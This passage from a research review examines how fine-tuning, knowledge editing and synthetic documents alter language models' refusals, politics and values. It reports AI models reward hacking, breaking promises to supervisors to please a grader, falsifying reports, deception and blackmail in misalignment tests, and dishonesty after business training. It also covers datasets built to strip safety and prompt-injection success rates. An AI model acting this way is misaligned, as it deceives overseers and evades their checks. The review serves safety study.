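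SafeOff's makers designed it to weaken safety, so training on it is not benign fine-tuning in the strict sense. Ordinary data would contain fewer such examples, and small shares did limited damage. When SafeOff made up half of a 1,000-example dataset, the trained model answered 15% of AdvBench requests without refusing, compared with 72% when SafeOff made up nine-tenths. But the hospital's new examples might unintentionally be of this kind. If the assistant used to decline questions about doses above the old limit, every new example that answers such a question trains it to comply where it once refused.

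However, initial refusals cannot be the whole explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 2% of the 100 Alpaca examples that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, so training on Alpaca gives it very little practice in overriding refusals. Yet Guo and colleagues brought the same model to 75.4% with 100 Alpaca examples.

### Learning rates and other settings

Differences in training settings probably explain much of that gap. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and the batch size is the number of examples each step averages over. Qi and colleagues had already found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), which selects unusually damaging harmless examples, also found more damage at higher learning rates.

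Kim and colleagues argue that poor settings cause most of the problem. By adjusting the learning rate, batch size and related settings, they cut unsafe answers after training on Dolly from 16.0% to 4.6%. Gentler settings might have worked only by teaching the model less, so they let the slower runs go through the data more times and checked that the models still followed instructions about equally well. They got the rate down to about 3% by keeping a running average of the weights:

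average(t) = η · average(t − 1) + (1 − η) · weights(t).

If η is 0.99, for example, each step moves the average only 1% of the way towards the newly trained weights, so the result stays closer to the original model.

These results seriously weaken the claim that harmless fine-tuning inevitably ruins safety. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 20, close to the settings that Qi and colleagues had called reckless, so 85.7% is nearer to a worst case than a typical one. But Kim and colleagues worked mainly with two small Llama models, and for their headline figures they counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock refusal phrase. A lower learning rate is also not enough by itself to preserve refusals. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Llama-3.1-8B was trained on Alpaca with all weights trainable,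 batches of eight and less than half of Guo and colleagues' learning rate, and it then complied with 74% to 83% of harmful requests.

Training on more examples does not always do more damage. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 5,000 examples did about as much damage as 100 when all the weights could change, but much more with LoRA. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, harm peaked at 50 to 100 selected examples and then declined, possibly because larger selections included more examples unrelated to safety. For a model that learns continually, the LoRA result matters most because a safeguard that holds for the first hundred examples may fail after several thousand.

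The kind of training may also matter. All the experiments above train models to imitate given answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) instead used reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, such as for a correct solution to a mathematics problem. It also limited how far the model's behaviour could move from the original. Models trained this way on mathematics and code kept their guardrails across five safety tests. This result may not apply to Composer, because its rewards come from users' reactions, which are less clear-cut than whether a solution is correct.

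### Restoring refusals

Lost refusals can be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that after a model was trained on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples returned the attack success rate to 0%, and that after 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 were enough. They also lowered the rate without any further training by making the model start its reply with an apology such as "I'm sorry", which suggests that the model had not forgotten how to refuse. The apology cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256 added examples.

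Mixing safety examples into the harmless data worked less well for Qi and colleagues. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca alone raised its harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. With 1,000 safety examples added, the rate still rose to 22.1%. Those examples were a small part of a dataset of about 50,000, and they did not come last. This favours the suggestion that developers should finish each update with a short round of safety training.

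An attack success rate of 0% can mislead, though, because a model that refuses everything also achieves it. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the SafeOff instructions with refusals as the answers, it refused every request, harmful or ordinary. With more varied refusals, it still refused 66.5% of ordinary requests, up from 3.0% before training. Guo and colleagues used far fewer safety examples and checked the restored models on three multiple-choice tests, which could miss an increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

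It is also unclear whether the models' values changed, since these experiments measured only answers to harmful requests. A model that stops refusing may care less about harm, or it may only have picked up the habit of starting every reply with an answer. The apology result fits a change of habit better, at least for the Llama version in which the apology restored nearly all refusals.

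## Experiments in which facts and skills change a model's values

Training on ordinary-looking facts and skills can weaken a model's refusals, and it can also change the model's political opinions, its honesty and how readily it goes along with a user's delusions. In most of the clear cases, the subject matter hid a slant in the data, such as a preference for free markets in answers about economics. There is less evidence that information without a slant can do the same, though it strongly affected the behaviour of one version of OpenAI's o3 model.

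### Economics answers with a political slant

For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat had Claude Opus 4 answer each of 200 economics questions from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced point of view. The answers were in dry academic prose, named no parties or politicians, and were all factually defensible. Every set of answers passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked the copies about subjects not covered in the training, such as criminal justice, medicine and holiday plans.

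Another model placed each reply on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), and the shift was the average score after training minus the average before:

Δ = s(after) − s(before).

The answers moved toward the training data on most subjects. More practical datasets, like those a company might use, had nearly as large an effect.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift on other subjects |
|---|---|---|
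| Economics, right-leaning | 200 | −0.186 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 200 | +0.168 |
| Business and finance advice, right-leaning | 62 | −0.135 |
| Business and finance advice, left-leaning | 62 | +0.131 |
| Workplace advice centred on diversity | 50 | +0.152 |

Judges from three other providers gave very similar scores, and multiple-choice questions that needed no judge showed the same pattern. Accuracy on math problems stayed within one percentage point of the original, so a developer who tested only the model's abilities would not have noticed the change.

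In a poster at a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Graham and colleagues report that one of the models gave an extreme answer to a harmless prompt 28% of the time. But not all of the models' behavior looks like a coherent ideology. The right-leaning economics model seems to have become more likely to follow a leading question in either direction. Its score on a 0-to-1 scale of extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left ones. The right-leaning models also chose "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" more often in questions about physical directions, which Graham and colleagues think may be a shallow association between words.

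The model already had some of these associations before training. When the researchers put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt, its answers on other subjects often shifted in the same direction as after training, but usually by less. This result alone does not show whether an auditor could use such shifts to predict a dataset's effects.

The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, which moved 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Answers in a chatbot's usual friendly tone also had a smaller effect than academic prose. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning model kept a clear shift in only two of ten subject areas. A deployed model that learns from many kinds of material at once might therefore drift less than these experiments suggest,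 unless most of its material leans the same way.

The slant can also be in the tone. Graham and colleagues rewrote 100 accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, without changing the facts, and trained a model on them. They then gave the model prompts from users with dangerous delusions and scored how firmly it pushed back. The score fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model corrected the mistake, while the trained one sympathised and called the wish for "decisive action" understandable. Training on marketing copy for supplements, whose claims were all backed by research, lowered the score to 0.59. A drug company's leaflet could therefore teach the hospital's assistant the correct new dose and also make it less willing to contradict a patient.

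### Opinions passed on through mathematics

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the balance of opinion in the training data directly. They took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree, for instance Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 datasets in which the first group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100%. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured which group each resembled:

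agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

Here n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ is the number on which it gives the second group's. A model that reproduced a 70/30 mixture exactly would score 0.7. The trained models generally exaggerated the imbalance, so a model trained on a 70/30 mixture would typically score above 0.7 on questions that the training covered. On other questions, the models leaned the same way, but less strongly. The exaggeration was weakest when training ended with reinforcement learning, and it shrank when the models reasoned before they answered.

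A second round of training by imitation on balanced data removed a model's existing preference, whatever the starting point, but direct preference optimisation on balanced data left models close to where they began. A strongly slanted model needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to return to the middle. In *Value Drifts* (2026), Bhatia and colleagues had already found that different methods can produce different values from the same data.

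A model's old preference could also persist after training gave it a new one. Liu and colleagues took models that now leaned Democratic and weakened the last change to their weights. This flipped 59% of the Democratic answers in models that had earlier leaned Republican, compared with 1% in models that had always leaned Democratic. Two models with the same score can therefore respond very differently to the next update.

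We would expect opinions in the data to change a model's opinions, but the last experiment is more worrying for anyone who wants to teach a model only facts and skills. Liu and colleagues picked pairs of models with opposite leanings and had each answer 5,000 questions from a dataset of common-sense puzzles, academic questions or math problems. They then trained smaller "student" models on these "teacher" models' answers. The students took on some of their teachers' leanings, across all three datasets and all three kinds of student. The student of a Democratic-leaning teacher agreed with Democrats more than the student of a Republican-leaning one, even when both were trained only on solutions to math problems. Filtering such data for opinions would remove nothing.

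### Balanced and accurate answers

In the study by Graham and colleagues, the data closest to plain information is the comparison data, which consists of balanced answers about economics. These answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right on other subjects. Language models typically lean left, so balanced answers may still be to the right of what the model would have said. If so, even data without a slant can shift a model's politics when it differs from the model's existing opinions.

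Training on accurate food-safety answers in a neutral style also made the model less credulous about other subjects, including parenting, architecture and hiring. However, the largest change, 0.27 on the 0–1 scale, was on the control questions. In the economics experiments, answers to the control questions barely changed, which Graham and colleagues took as a sign that the other shifts were ideological. By the same reasoning, the food-safety result could be mostly a change of style.

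### Documents about how AI systems behave

Information about AI may have a special influence on a model, because the model can apply it to its own role. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus generated documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

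The test offered two actions in each of 4,174 scenarios. In one, the model designs its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Tice and colleagues based their documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and held back the rest. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any later training.

| Training text | Questions that the documents covered | Held-back questions |
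|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that stories of bad AI make models bad. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence of an effect. The model had seen nearly 3,000 documents for each covered question and might just have learned the answers, but it did even better on the questions that Tice and colleagues had held back.

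The advantage shrank but survived later training for helpfulness and safety. When a prompt also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on documents about aligned AI chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary one. The version trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen a kind of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If that is right, the effect of a text on a model's values depends on the training that follows as well as on the text itself.

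Tice and colleagues found that the documents about aligned AI were almost as effective when added only in the last 1% of the initial training as when included throughout. The final model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time when the documents were added late, compared with 13.2% when they appeared throughout. This suggests that a fairly small update could also make a finished model more or less aligned. But the experiment used small models, one training run per version and multiple-choice questions, which are a poor substitute for observing a model use real tools.

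Other work has had mixed results. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), training on documents about the principles in a model's constitution has improved behaviour, and the improvements lasted through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the hypothesis of Tice and colleagues and found that the benefits tended to disappear after reasoning training, with no clear gain on more realistic tests.

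These documents describe an AI that turns down power and explain its reasons, which makes them close to a role model rather than value-free facts like a drug dose. The experiment shows that descriptions can shape a model's conduct without instructing it how to behave, but it does not show that facts about the wider world do so.

### Skills that bring bad conduct with them

Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour across many areas that appears after a model is trained on a narrow, flawed task. In the best-known experiment, by Betley and colleagues, a model learned to write insecure code without telling the user, and then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. One explanation is that training more easily turns the model into the sort of character who would write such code than teaches it the one bad habit. Good behaviour may spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement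 learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements in areas outside the training.

Insecure code is obviously bad to teach, but a commercial model also behaved worse after training in useful skills, which is more troubling for post-deployment learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The testers found no clear cases of the worrying conduct discussed in earlier system cards. To explain the difference, Anthropic says it had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. It found that this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and dropped it for Opus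 4.8.

The newer model was a worse shopkeeper than Opus 4.7, falling for scammers more easily and negotiating poorer deals. It finished with $2,992 at the "max" effort setting, against $10,937 for Opus 4.7, and with $5,787 at the "high" setting, against $7,971. Anthropic is working on ways to teach business skills without the dishonesty, so it thinks it may be possible to separate the two.

Opus 4.8 was also less resistant to some prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, single attacks succeeded 7.0% of the time in coding tasks, up from 2.3% for Opus 4.7, and 7.1% of the time when the model operated a computer, up from 0.5%. In web browsing, the success rate fell from 40.0% for Opus 4.7 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8, though the testers had designed those attacks against Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not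 attribute any of these differences to the dropped training, although a model with less practice against hostile agents might well be easier to trick.

The case is worth taking seriously because a company gave up a commercially useful skill over it, but it is weak as an experiment. Anthropic publishes no comparison of two models that differ only in the business training, and does not say which part of that training did the damage. It reports that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, but other changes between the versions could explain much of that improvement.

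### A model that sides with its grader

During training, Opus 4.8 speculated more and more about how its work would be graded. Anthropic calls this the most concerning trend in that training, though it found little effect on the model's behaviour. Such a tendency is hard to test, because a model that aims for its grader's approval behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

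Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training. They gave each version new beliefs through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. The test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

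| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version gave much more weight to the grader's preferences. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. For a style f, they compared how often the model used it in the two conditions:

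gap = logit R(grader wants f, rival wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, rival wants f).

R is the share of programs with that style, and logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)), which keeps the measure from flattening out near 0% or 100%. For the broken promises, the gap is about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap grew during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties, though the growth was uncertain in some tests. The gap changed much less in conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, so the late version had not simply become more obedient to any authority in the documents.

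In Savage's terms, the documents changed the model's probabilities, and the reinforcement learning seems to have changed its utilities. The documents stated what graders and leaders prefer and avoided describing how any AI behaves, so the model could not have been imitating an example. This experiment is therefore the best evidence here that information alone can change a model's conduct, though the information was false. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. That made the model behave well, but for a reason its developers could not rely on.

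The situations in the documents were much like the test, so a passing remark about grading would probably have less effect. Released models also go through safety training, which these versions had not. But a deployed assistant could easily come across true information of this kind. If the hospital's assistant had the same disposition, it might leave out its warnings after reading in a memo that reviewers mark down long answers.

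### Telling a model that cheating is acceptable

Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Højmark and colleagues found that it is associated with stronger attention to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 in a version trained to reward hack. Other researchers have found that models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned more broadly.

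One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, so that it does not come to see itself as a cheat. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether changing the model's beliefs beforehand could give the same protection. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. Then they gave it coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass with hacks such as ending the program before the tests ran.

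After seeing the documents, the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, as intended, defended its view in debates and approved more of its own hacks. But once it had learned to hack, it was more misaligned than a model that had learned to hack without seeing the documents. Its average misalignment scores across ten measures, including deception, blackmail and framing a colleague, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in different runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. An inoculation prompt kept misalignment close to the level of models that had not learned to hack.

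Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents could not break a link between cheating and bad character that the model had formed in its original training, and may even have strengthened it. They found new links easier to create. When they trained the model on documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, its answers to ethical questions relied more on consequences after it had learned to hack. Neither the documents nor the hacking had this effect alone. Facts a model learns can therefore leave its values unchanged until it later learns a related skill.

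These results come from one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or better-designed collection of documents might have worked. They are still a reason not to rely on what a model says about its values after an update, since this model gave the desired answers and then generalised in the opposite direction. The inoculation prompt worked better, but developers can use it only when they already know that a lesson is harmful. In ordinary use, people may not notice that a model is learning to cheat until it has already learned to.

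## What editing single facts does to the rest of a model

Knowledge editing changes a model's answer about one fact by making a small, calculated change to its weights. An edit contains only a subject, such as the name of a drug, and a new answer, which is the closest researchers have come to an update that contains nothing but a fact. The economics answers and the documents about AI in the earlier experiments also carried a tone, an emphasis or a description of someone's conduct, any of which could have shifted the model's values. If edits still change how a model behaves elsewhere, the style of the training data can't be the cause.

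### How ROME changes one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which starts by finding the layers where a model recalls facts. For example, a GPT model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers ran the model on this prompt and recorded its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually made the model's answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one recorded activation and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

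The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last piece of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of the effect at that position came from the feed-forward part of the middle layers, which processes each piece of text separately.

ROME treats one weight matrix there, W, as a store of key-value pairs. The key k is a list of numbers that represents the subject, and the value Wk carries what the model recalls about it. To change a fact, ROME computes the subject's key, k\*, by averaging the activations for its name after 50 short random texts. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model give the new answer without changing how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the matrix:

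Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Ŵ is the edited matrix, and Λ is the rescaled difference between the wanted value and the current one. C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C. The added term has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The formula maps k\* exactly to the new value and changes the values of the sampled keys as little as possible.

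Here is a two-dimensional example, with a semicolon between the rows of each matrix. Let W be [1 0; 0 1], so that every value equals its key. Suppose the sample contains only two keys, (1, 0) for the drug in the hospital's new guideline and (1, 1) for a second drug. Then C = [2 1; 1 1] and C⁻¹ = [1 −1; −1 2]. To change the first drug's value from (1, 0) to (3, 0), ROME computes C⁻¹k\* = (1, −1) and Λ = (2, 0), so

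Ŵ = [1 0; 0 1] + [2 −2; 0 0] = [3 −2; 0 1].

The first drug now has the value (3, 0), and the second keeps (1, 1). But the edit also made an unintended change to a third drug, whose key (0, 1) was missing from the sample. Its value went from (0, 1) to (−2, 1). In real models, keys have thousands of dimensions and the sample is far larger, so one edit usually disturbs any other fact much less than this.

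To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements to insert. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more likely than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. For facts about similar subjects, which should not have changed, the true answer was more likely in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer inserted the false statements just as reliably but reduced the 78.1% to 40.4%.

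These results show that ROME can write a fact into a middle layer, but they don't prove that the model had stored the original fact there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports surprising differences between where this kind of tracing locates facts and where editing works. ROME also edits in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change which landmark it gives when prompted about Seattle.

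### Many edits at once

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the method to about 100 times as many edits as other approaches could handle. Its editor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. In each, it looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖².

K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values, K₀ and V₀ hold a sample of those to preserve, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. λ sets the weight given to preservation. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't have to match the new values exactly, so it can give up a little accuracy on the new facts to do less damage to the old ones.

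The old facts can still shift slightly with each edit. *AlphaEdit* (2024) tries to stop this with a projection, P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. It applies ΔP instead of Δ, and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀,

so the preserved keys keep their values however large the edit is. SafeAnchor applies a similar idea to safety behaviour.

In the two-dimensional example, a change whose rows point along (1, −1) doesn't affect the output for the second drug's key, (1, 1). If the third drug's key also needs protection, no direction is left and AlphaEdit can't change anything. With real models, AlphaEdit avoids this problem by treating directions that the sampled keys hardly use as free. The protection therefore depends on the sample and isn't guaranteed for facts outside it.

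How well the method works also depends on the model's design. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the main editing results on the original three models. But after 2,000 CounterFact edits, Phi-3 assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one only 49% of the time, and Gemma-2 only 45%. Gemma-2 rescales the output of the edited layer, which may break the assumption that an edit simply adds to the model's later calculations.

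### Damage from accumulated edits

Most editing methods leave a model's general abilities intact for only a few dozen edits, according to *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). After 10,000 separate edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, the models in that study answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reported that an edited model usually loses facts slowly and then collapses.

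AlphaEdit delays the collapse. When Suresh and Hariharan extended the test from 2,000 to 5,000 edits, the share of edits that held fell from over 97% to about 49% in all four models they tested, roughly the rate expected from guessing between the old and new answers. GPT-J returned to 98% after 10,000 edits, but they could not tell whether the recovery was real.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, offer an explanation for why a model's abilities collapse after many edits. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple input-output patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. When they rebuilt Llama 3's feed-forward matrices from only the strongest patterns, which held 5% of the total strength, the model kept about 63% of its performance on language tests. These patterns were also the most sensitive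 to random changes. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, their directions turned almost at right angles to the originals while the model's abilities collapsed.

Their remedy, REVIVE, removes any part of an edit that involves the strongest patterns. In one GPT-J layer, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised a standard measure of the weights' size from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 with REVIVE.

In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the growth in the weights to how editing methods handle earlier edits. If a method ignores them, the upper limit on the weights' size rises in proportion to the number of edits. If it is only designed to avoid disturbing them, the limit rises with the logarithm of that number. The paper derives an update that also revises the earlier changes, so that in a single layer the result is the same as entering all the facts at once, and the limit stays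 constant. The proof assumes that keys and required changes stay bounded, but this can fail once a model is close to collapse.

The number of edits a model can withstand varies widely. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested longer passages, which are closer to a medical guideline than CounterFact's single statements are, and found that two competing editing methods ruined a model within 100 edits.

| Source | Model and editor | General ability |
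|---|---|---|
| *ManiEdit* | Qwen2.5-7B, AnyEdit or RECT | Near zero after 100 edits |
| *ManiEdit* | Qwen2.5-7B, ManiEdit | Near its original level after 500 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, MEMIT | Near zero after 3,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | Collapsed after 8,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, several editors with REVIVE | 86% kept on average after 10,000 |
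| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, revised MEMIT | 70.5% on MMLU after 10,000, against 72.5% after 1,000 |

The last result is impressive, since 91.3% of the 10,000 edits also held. But the locality score, which is meant to measure how often a model keeps its original answers to unrelated prompts, was only 8.8% on CounterFact, down from 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits. A good MMLU score therefore doesn't show that the edits changed only the facts they targeted.

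### Trusting the wrong document

Edits can also change how a model weighs evidence about facts that nobody edited. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 other facts. The model saw a passage that supported or contradicted the answer it remembered, and Anand measured

M = log P(alternative answer) − log P(remembered answer).

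If M is far from zero, the model strongly prefers one of the answers. In a useful system, strong preferences are the most likely to be right, so the system can decline to answer when M is close to zero. Anand measured the average error rate as the system answered more questions, starting with those it was most confident about. That average rose by 0.102 after MEMIT edits and by 0.107 after gentle LoRA training on one fact at a time. Random noise of the same size as the LoRA changes raised it by only 0.005.

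The LoRA training left MMLU accuracy unchanged at 62.75% but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Random noise that did similar damage to text prediction cut MMLU accuracy to 37.25%, yet it harmed the model's judgement of evidence less than the training did.

When the model had to answer from retrieved documents, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1% after the LoRA training and to 45.4% after MEMIT. The test was deliberately hard, with a correct, an outdated, and a misleading document for every question. With a second model, Mistral-7B, the size of the effect varied threefold depending on the order of the same 1,000 edits.

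Knowing which source to trust is a disposition rather than a fact, though not a moral value, and the hospital's assistant would need it whenever it read a leaflet or a guideline. The damage was also hard to locate, because MEMIT had changed five layers and applying any one layer's change alone had almost no effect.

The usual tests for editing methods would not have detected this damage. In three of Anand's five combinations of model and editing method, MMLU scores fell to chance while every edit still appeared successful.

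### Safety scores after editing

In *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind*, the best-known early warning about safety, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) used ROME to insert one answer to an unethical question into Llama-2-7b-chat, then asked it other unethical questions. After an edit about weapons technology, the share of unethical answers rose from 35.3% to 74.3% on that topic, but only from 26.4% to 28.5% on other topics. After an edit about fake news, it rose from 30.1% to 66.0% on that topic and from 30.4% to 34.5% on others. The share often changed little on the milder subjects of another dataset, such as health and history.

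Hazra and colleagues describe the inserted answers as accurate but sensitive. A safe model should have refused to give them, so each edit taught the model to comply in addition to teaching it the answer. The study is good evidence that one edit can weaken refusals on a topic. It only weakly suggests that inserting a neutral fact would do so, though an automated search has since found shifts in answers to ethical questions after a single ROME edit. Anyone who can edit a model's weights could also misuse these methods to plant falsehoods or weaken its safeguards.

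Li and colleagues edited ordinary facts and still found lower safety scores, in some cases after only dozens of edits. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, which tests whether it recognises toxic statements. Neither measures refusals. Suresh and Hariharan came closer to measuring them with XSTest, which mixes requests a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound alarming. Llama 3 8B's score held steady until about 5,000 AlphaEdit edits and then dropped sharply. But its reading comprehension collapsed at about the same point, so the model may have lost its ability to understand the requests rather than its tendency to refuse them.

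General damage can also make a model look safer. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied edits meant to stop models from giving harmful answers. Unsafe answers largely disappeared, but in some models this was partly because the output had broken down into repetition such as "Car. Car. Car.", which a safety classifier labels harmless. Li and colleagues also saw safety scores improve after 100 edits with many editing methods. A safety score after editing means little unless researchers also check that the model can still write sensible answers.

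### Editing moral judgements

If a model stores facts and values in different places, an editing method built for facts should struggle to change values. Ripa and Davies (2026) tested this in *CounterMoral* with more than 1,200 edits drawn from four schools of ethics. Each edit replaced a usual judgement about an action with an unusual one, such as changing what cheating on an exam illustrates from "dishonesty" to "creativity". They used several methods to edit GPT-2 XL and measured how often the new judgement became the model's top prediction.

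| Method | Original wording | Action reworded | Linking verb reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning one layer | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| LoRA | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| SERAC (a separate model answers edited questions) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| IKE (examples in the prompt) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

ROME succeeded every time with the original wording, so the part of the network it edits can store a moral verdict as easily as the location of a building. If a developer allowed changes only to the weights that ROME edits, those changes could still alter the model's values.

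The edits rarely carried over when Ripa and Davies reworded the action. They suggest that moral reasoning may be more widely distributed across a model's weights than factual knowledge. They also give a simpler explanation. ROME attaches a new value to the key for a particular subject, and a reworded question about the Space Needle normally still contains that name. "Cheating on an exam" has no such name, so rewording it as "bending the rules during an exam" produces a different key. Edits to facts about unnamed things might fail in the same way.

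LoRA may have done better because training that isn't tied to a single key let it learn a broader association. Ripa and Davies instead take its results as a sign that external steering may suit moral concepts better than direct changes to the weights, but a LoRA model also runs on changed weights.

Side effects on other judgements appeared tiny. However, the first test for side effects gave every method the same score, and Ripa and Davies call its replacement limited. The experiment also measured how a small model from 2019 completes sentences. A model that calls cheating creative has not necessarily become more willing to cheat, so even a perfect score would have shown control over the model's moral vocabulary, not its conduct.

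### How deeply an edit implants a fact

An edit might spare a model's values only because the model has barely learned the fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3.3 70B treats an implanted claim like its other knowledge. The paper compared implanting claims with AlphaEdit, with a persuasive prompt, and with synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that Højmark and colleagues used to give o3 beliefs about its grader.

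Slocum and colleagues begin synthetic document fine-tuning by describing a world in which the claim is true. A language model then proposes kinds of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for specific ones, and writes and revises them. The researchers train the target model with LoRA on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document starts with a marker. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

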